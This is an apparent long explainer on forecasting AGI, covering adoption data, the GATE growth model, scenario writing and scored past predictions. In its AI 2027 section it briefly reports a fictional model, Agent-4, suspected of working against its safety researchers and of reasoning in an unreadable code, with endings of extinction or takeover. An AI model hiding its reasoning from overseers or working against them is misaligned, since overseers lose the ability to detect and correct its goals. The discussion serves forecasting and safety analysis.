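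In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove every machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The better design was a small motor on each machine, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, cheaper factories. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts that this design, which now looks obvious, took decades to arrive. The large gains came from redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap a building that still worked.

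By David's figures, electric motors provided just under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it two decades later. By 1930, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), electricity provided 80%. These three points lie close to a logistic curve on which the odds double every five years. The odds for AI's share of work hours are doubling about twice as quickly on the faster estimate, and no faster than electricity's did on the slower one. Electricity's share of factory power is more fairly compared with AI's hours of use than with the 62% of adults who have adopted AI, because a machine with an electric motor used electricity whenever it ran.

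### Why AI might spread faster

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* compares generative AI with the personal computer, which about 20% of people used three years after its introduction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the two-month figure counts only people who were curious, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Both sides are partly right. Software is cheap to distribute and needs no new buildings or machinery, which removes one of the delays David described, but people still have to learn to reorganise the work.

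AI might shorten that delay as well by helping to deploy itself. Coding agents can already connect a model to a company's old databases, and an AI tutor could teach the staff to use it. People still do much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their needs. More capable agents could take over most of this work, but they couldn't grant a licence or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

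An industry can also change without its existing firms adapting. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI able to improve itself would not make institutions adopt it any faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) replies that new firms built around AI may take the slow adopters' customers. Starting a competitor would have been expensive in 1900, when it needed a factory, but a new accounting firm might need little more than computing power. Competing this way is harder where newcomers need a licence, a hospital or a long record of trust.

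The most important reply for AGI forecasts is that an AI company can use a system before anyone else has it. The company needs no sales team to do this, and few outside rules apply to software used only internally. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own researchers already use AI far more intensively than the average worker. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore run for months while the national figures hardly changed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption among insurers is almost no evidence about when AGI will exist, though it is good evidence about when insurance jobs will change.

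### GATE: what if use followed at once?

Economists have also tried to model the whole chain from computing power to economic growth. The most ambitious attempt is *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three linked parts:

- **Compute.** Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, with diminishing returns and extra costs for expanding very quickly.
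- **Automation.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all work tasks. The compute left over from training runs "digital workers" that carry them out.
- **The economy.** Digital workers, people and capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more compute.

The user supplies the effective compute at which automation begins (S) and the amount at which AI can do everything (T). Between them, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute (C):

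share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, S is 10^30 FLOP and T is 10^36 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 15 percentage points. At the 14-fold annual growth calculated earlier, going from 10% to 100% takes a little over five years.

Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much automating the others can raise output. GATE represents this with a parameter, ρ, whose default value of −0.65 makes tasks poor substitutes for one another. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and digital workers are unlimited, but the displaced people leave the labour force. Labour's total contribution can then rise at most 2^(1 ÷ 0.65), or 2.9-fold. If those people move to the other half of the tasks, doubling the number of workers there, the limit is 5.8-fold. With 30% of tasks automated and all displaced people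 reassigned, the limit is about 2.5-fold. If that 2.5-fold rise were spread over five years and capital kept pace, output would still grow about 20% a year.

The full model gives similar results. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with a recent world average of about 3%. They then added three constraints that slow growth: companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks. With these constraints, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), adds that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions about research.

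Some of the model's outputs are implausible. By default it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, at least 25 times actual spending, and they can't fully explain why. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions.

GATE's greatest weakness as a guide to deployment is that it barely models deployment. It counts a task as automated once AI is able to do it, and assumes that firms then use AI wherever that pays. It has no regulators and no users who are slow to learn, and a single planner who wants to maximise everyone's long-run consumption makes all the decisions. It also assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. Its value for T is as hard to justify as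 Cotra's anchors were. GATE also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research in other fields, an omission that makes its forecast slower rather than faster.

Other economists start from very different assumptions and forecast much less growth. Cunningham (2025) compares forecasts of the extra annual growth from AI: about 30% from GATE, 0.2% in a paper from the International Monetary Fund, and 0.4% to 1.3% in one from the OECD. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts 0.15%. Its report, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, bases its adoption timeline on the spread of the web and cloud computing. GATE assumes that AI keeps improving and spreads at once, while Penn Wharton assumes tools like today's that spread at the usual speed. Neither covers very capable AI that spreads slowly, which is what Narayanan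 and Kapoor expect.

### Use, revenue and jobs in 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The two results don't conflict, because the Census counts firms and Gallup counts people. A large employer that uses AI adds one firm to the Census count and perhaps thousands of people to Gallup's.

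Profits have changed less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports on a survey of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, and firms in most of the countries expected to use generative AI less.

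By contrast, AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, doubling every 3.3 months, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Growth slowed to 47% over the latest quarter, a doubling every 5.4 months, and the company made an operating loss. Todd adds that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, well ahead of most forecasts.

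Revenue can double every few months while the odds of use at work take more than two years to double, because the two measure different things. A programmer who sets ten agents to work overnight may cost an employer hundreds of times as much as a colleague who asks a chatbot for help with emails, but the agents' overnight work adds nothing to the hours of use that surveys record. Revenue would grow fast and hours slowly if a few customers, mostly in software, were using AI very heavily. Revenue is also a poor measure of value to customers, who may be experimenting or overspending. Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world pays roughly $50 trillion for labour each year, and $100 billion in revenue is only 0.2% of that.

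AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. In the surveys, hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours in about a year and a half, or 0.4 percentage points a year. Even if workers turned all of that time into extra output, the gain would be hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity. The lack of a large effect therefore doesn't show that AI is useless to the people who use it, or rule out a large effect later, since on an S-shaped curve most of the growth is still to come.

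Metaculus forecasts, taken together, suggest that AI will be deployed slowly after AGI arrives. The median forecast on the platform's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. The platform's median date for the first general AI system is November 2030. If both forecasts are right, the US would still have nearly as many jobs as today about five years after AGI, although different people may have answered the two questions.

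### Permission and trust

Driverless cars are a useful test because the technology already works well by an ordinary measure of safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

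On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, as Carscoops (November 2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

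The ban stopped Waymo's freeway driving in a month when a forecaster extrapolating its crash rate would have expected more of it. Regulators respond to particular failures as well as to averages, and a car that ignores a police roadblock worries them for reasons the crash rate doesn't measure. The S-shaped curve also doesn't allow for a decline in use. City rides continued, however, so the ban delayed only one use of the technology.

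In Utah, officials set the pace in advance. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
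| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Today's best models could very probably discuss far more drugs, but a better model wouldn't get the company to its 500th patient any sooner, because that depends on how quickly people with acne sign up. At 50 sign-ups a week, it would take ten weeks rather than decades.

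Extending permission for AI prescribing to riskier drugs and other states is slower, because officials there may want their own evidence first. But a willing government can expand permission quickly, as Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. The list of permitted drugs, the number of participating states and the errors physicians find would help forecast AI prescribing more than another medical benchmark would.

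## Scenarios: describing a path instead of a date

California's freeway ban and Utah's prescribing pilot were decisions by officials, and trend lines don't include such decisions. A scenario can include them because it is a story in which AI progress leads governments and companies to act, and their actions change what happens next. But people write scenarios for different purposes, and the year in a scenario's title may be a prediction, a goal or just a setting.

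### Three kinds of scenario

- A *predicted path* is the writers' best guess about what will happen, so they are wrong if events turn out differently.
- A *test case* is a situation for trying out a plan. It has to be possible, but nobody has to say how likely it is.
- A *recommended path* describes what the writers think people should do and what they expect to follow.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office calls them tools rather than predictions and gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies in each future.

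### *AI 2027*: a predicted path

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, they said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. They drew on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 readers, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies.

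The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. The AI then passes four milestones within the year:

| Milestone | Date in the story | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
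| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Do the same for all the mental work in AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | Do AI research vastly better than any person |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Do every kind of mental work much better than any person |

To date the later milestones, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long each step would take if only people worked on the software, then shortened the estimate to allow for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people four years takes three months if AI makes the work 16 times as fast. The assumed speed-ups allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI does the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each running at 30 times human speed, yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By June, they improve ten times as fast. Since algorithms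 had supplied about half of all progress and growth in computing power the other half, overall progress in June is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and decides against it in the "slowdown" ending. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

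Only the race ending is a full prediction, because it describes what the writers thought most plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards as a conditional forecast, asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending as a whole, although they think slowing down is the better choice.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also claim much less accuracy for 2027 than for 2025 and 2026. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends, and measured progress has so far followed those trends more slowly. After that, the dates depend on how much AI speeds up research. During 2027, their scenario moves from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything. They thought this change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

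### *AI 2040*: a recommended path

The same group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, so quoting 2040 as the group's forecast puts the date ten years too late.

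The year is only a loose recommendation. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligence follows soon after the final safety milestone only for "narrative flow". He thinks people should wait until 2100 if making superintelligence safe takes that long.

The plan has roughly five steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
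2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. They set a limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most gifted people, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
5. Once they are confident that the AI is safe, they give it final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and later allow superintelligence.

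Alexander says that in *AI 2040* the American government makes only good choices because the writers decided it would, while everyone else acts as the writers really expect, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The scenario's recommendation therefore contains predictions about how others would act. A critic can accept that the United States should offer China this deal and still doubt that China would agree.

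Some of these predictions also determine how long the plan can last. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to produce a dangerous lead, which is one reason the plan tries to finish within a decade or two. If inspectors found only 95%, the hidden share would be more than three times as large, and the countries would probably have less time.

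Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even then. These figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Such a low probability would be a serious fault if Plan A were a prediction, but it is a recommendation, which can be right even if nobody follows it. Kokotajlo makes this defence in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

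### RAND's exercises: test cases with people in them

A test case can also stop at a crisis, where real people say what they would do. RAND does this in its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour games in which participants advise the American president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine crises in the first year or so, with more than 1,400 person-hours of play, or about 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

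*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one crisis scenario, "Two Moonshots". First, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable before they could give advice.

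The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they took AGI to be. Someone who pictures an AI that can rapidly improve itself may think the president has weeks to act, while someone who pictures a very good office assistant may see no emergency. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

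Because the participants brought their own definitions of AGI, the exercises can't show that a definition causes a recommendation. People who already favour drastic action may prefer a definition that justifies it. RAND could distinguish between these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different definitions and the same crisis. In either case, the results are a good reason to agree on a definition before a crisis.

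### The conjunction problem

A detailed scenario is true only if all its parts are true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Adding detail can never make a story more probable. "China steals a leading American AI model" must be at least as likely as "China steals OpenBrain's second model in February 2027". Yet detail tends to make a story more convincing. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges this risk and links it to the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. It warns that writers can make this mistake too, since they have pictured their own scenario in far more detail than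 any other.

However, the 11% applies only to the exact path. If the theft in *AI 2027* never happens, superintelligence could still arrive in the same month. Three mutually exclusive paths to AGI by 2030, each with an 11% chance, would together give AGI a 33% chance by then. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story therefore can't refute its date unless every step is necessary.

Dates have a related problem, because delays can be much longer than time savings. *AI 2027* goes from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, in three stages. If three independent stages each had a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year, three months would be both the most likely length and the median for each stage. A writer who always chose the most likely next event would therefore produce a scenario lasting nine months.

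| Stages that take a year | Total time | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 22% |
| One | 18 months | 43% |
| Two | 27 months | 29% |
| All three | 36 months | 6% |

The median total is 18 months, twice as long as the writer's story. The difference shrinks if the stages tend to be fast or slow together, as they might if the same AI does the work in all three. Simulating the whole sequence many times avoids the problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues published simulated distributions for these stages alongside the story.

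### When an unlikely scenario is still useful

The usual reply is that a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Armed forces plan for wars they don't expect, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way. Writing a scenario can also expose a gap in a plan. While drafting *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace the best coders. It then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The group added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed its real policy priorities.

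Preparing for one event in a scenario can make sense for the same reason. Suppose protecting AI models from foreign spies costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the spies would otherwise steal them. The protection is worth buying if the chance of theft is above 5%. That chance includes theft by any country in any year, which is far more likely than the specific theft in *AI 2027*.

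A scenario's accuracy matters when someone takes a probability or a date from it, as a university would if it closed a four-year course because of *AI 2027*. Accuracy also matters when a plan works only if events follow the scenario. The AI Futures Project considers such plans perhaps the biggest risk of writing scenarios, and advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

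Scenarios without likelihoods are also of limited help in setting budgets. An official who tests a policy against the five British scenarios may find that it fails in two, but still can't tell whether fixing it is worth more than spending the money elsewhere. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. It may be right, but anyone who pays to prepare for one future instead of another has made a rough judgement of their likelihoods. And writers who claim accuracy, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, can't excuse wrong dates by saying that their scenario was useful.

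### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect what AI companies and governments do, and so affect the outcome it predicts. The best-documented precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies coordinate their research and investment. Gordon Moore, who made the observation, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. No one knows how much more slowly chips would have improved without the target.

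Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon might work in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI and make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. These effects are plausible, but Sarma and colleagues don't measure them. Investors might put just as much money into AI because of its revenue, whatever the forecasts.

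| Forecast or scenario | What the evidence shows | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | The chip industry planned around it | How much it sped up progress |
| *AI 2027* | Millions read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance | That it changed a policy or an investment |
| Britain's earlier AI scenarios | Government departments tested policies against them | That the policies became better |
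| China's 12-month target in RAND's exercise | Advice depended on how much time participants thought they had | That officials in a real crisis would react in the same way |

If forecasts that AGI will arrive soon do attract investment, some of the evidence for them is circular. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy spending on AI as a sign that informed people expect rapid progress. But if investors are spending because they have read the forecasts, their spending partly reflects those forecasts and is weaker evidence for them. The spending would still make AGI arrive sooner if it paid for more computing power. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power would then move their dates earlier, which might attract more investment.

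A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* frightened governments into slowing AI down, superintelligence would arrive later than in the story, and the forecast would look wrong because people had listened to it. Anyone who publishes a warning should therefore state what they expect to happen if nobody acts on it. *AI 2040* does this clearly by giving two dates, 2030 without an agreement and 2040 with one. But the AI Futures Project can't blame a missed date on its own influence unless it can point to a decision that the warning changed.

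### What a scenario leaves out

A finished set of scenarios doesn't show how many others its writers rejected. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed 19 as implausible or inconsistent. Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13, which left out eight plausible ones. The 2026 edition has a sixth uncertainty, which would double the number of combinations to 64, but it still has only five scenarios.

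The futures kept in a scenario set can also tie separate assumptions together. In the 2026 set, the only future in which AI progress takes off also has weak security and little international cooperation. A department could test a policy in all five futures without finding out how it would work if AI improved very fast while countries cooperated well. The two endings of *AI 2027* share even more, since they are identical until the committee's vote. If AI research speeds up much less than *AI 2027* assumes, both endings come too early.

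*AI 2040* covers more ground, with five possible futures that Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But a reader commenting under the announcement points out that the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies in any of them. The reader argues that the government has the legal powers to do so, and that candidates competing to look tough on AI would have strong reasons to promise it.

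Finally, a scenario's writers choose which events can change its outcome. *AI 2027* has two endings that depend on one vote, which makes the future seem to depend on ten people in October 2027. An earlier event in the story may matter as much. In March, OpenBrain's AI stops reasoning in English and starts using a dense numerical code that people can't easily read. A side note explains that if the AI still reasoned mostly in honest English, researchers would spot dangerous goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". *AI 2027* doesn't include an ending for that version. In August, China's diplomats also approach the United States about a treaty and get nowhere. *AI 2027* covers this in only a few lines, although the whole of *AI 2040* depends on such an agreement.

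## How past forecasts have scored

Anyone can now check the parts of *AI 2027* that describe 2025 and most of 2026, because they name benchmark scores, revenues and dates. Several surveys and tournaments also asked about results on a stated day, and many of those days have passed. Most AGI dates can't be scored yet. If a forecaster gives AGI even odds by 2035, one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 50% was a good estimate, even in 2035. The only AGI dates that have passed are the earliest ones. All of those were wrong, unless one accepts the claims that AGI already exists, but their failure doesn't help in judging the later dates.

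### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster dated only superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

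The predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala examined often differed by fifty years. Just over a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions shared the older ones' biases. They found little support for the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of their own expected death.

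The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts predict similar dates, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then regrouped the data. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

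Predictions still clustered around twenty years out after the correction, but this is weak evidence of bias. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) puts more weight on who makes predictions. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, which could make the median predicted date around two decades earlier. People are also more likely to publish predictions about the near future, which could make it a few years earlier still. Many of the 95 predictions also remain open. For example, a 2010 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away refers to a date between 2026 and 2035.

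Forecasts of particular milestones offer more to score. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for 32 of them, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results after ChatGPT appeared. Its broadest assessment is that the experts were "just right", though an average can be right while individual dates are too early or too late.

### Benchmarks: mostly too slow

Forecasts of AI test scores have usually been too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the real scores fell at the far edge of what they had thought possible. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

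The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered much more ground. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have answers so far. This is how much probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

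| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Superforecasters and experts scored almost identically across all subjects, but the experts did clearly better on AI.

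People who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest newsletter in which 421 people forecast the end-of-2025 values of several measures.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
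| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% while some forecasters were still answering. Even so, the group's forecasts were far too low on only one of the five benchmarks and somewhat too high on another.

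The survey's median forecast did much worse on revenue, which came in at nearly twice the predicted figure. Two errors of about equal size account for the miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the real one, about $6.4 billion, was 1.4 times as high. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, which is 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth that the forecast implied.

Todd had access to more recent results, but his forecasts were further off. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was lower than the AI Digest group had already forecast for the end of 2025. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On both tests he had expected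 higher scores than the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public on the panel.

He did well on the 80% time horizon. He forecast six hours by the end of 2026, while most of the panel expected three, which models had already reached in April. From 18 months of results, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

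### A famous open problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a well-known open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that.

LEAP's experts came closer in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast was right, but it didn't indicate that the event was about a year away. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had made a similar distinction between progress that needs only steady work, which they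 thought people could predict, and progress that needs an insight, which they thought people could not. Forecasters in 2025 apparently agreed that mathematics needed insights, but AI had them sooner than they expected.

A few people expected progress too soon. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's annual collection of dated claims, marks that forecast as false. He missed by about nine months. A tally of right and wrong answers would count his forecast as wrong but would not yet count against the researchers who said 2054, although his forecast was much more useful.

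### Company leaders and the economy

Taylor's collection also includes forecasts by the heads of AI companies. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she judges mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. She judges that false too, "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines written is a poor measure of who is doing the work.

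Other claims are still open. Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure", so his deadline is the end of 2026. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

Taylor finds that the predictions she scored for 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right because they draw on different kinds of predictions. Taylor collects striking public statements and notes that people who make them tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relies mainly on panels that had to answer every question. The public statements also tend to be about AI replacing people, while many of the panels' questions are about test scores.

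Todd's rule for reading company leaders is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. By that rule, Amodei's 90% would be due between September 2025 and September 2026. Nobody has tested the rule on much longer forecasts, where the same factor of one to three would turn "AGI in two years" into two to six years.

Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. One commentator, who predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, was badly wrong. However, forecasting little change is usually safe. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change on every question. Forecasting GDP correctly therefore shows less skill than forecasting FrontierMath correctly would have.

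### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. She scored these forecasts on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
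| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably | Make a very good ten-hour text game: no |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

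Her probabilities imply that AI should complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At a steady rate, it would have completed about three by mid-August. It had completed four, counting the probable and "in spirit" cases, which is a third more than expected. That fits her estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but counting one fewer success would remove the difference.

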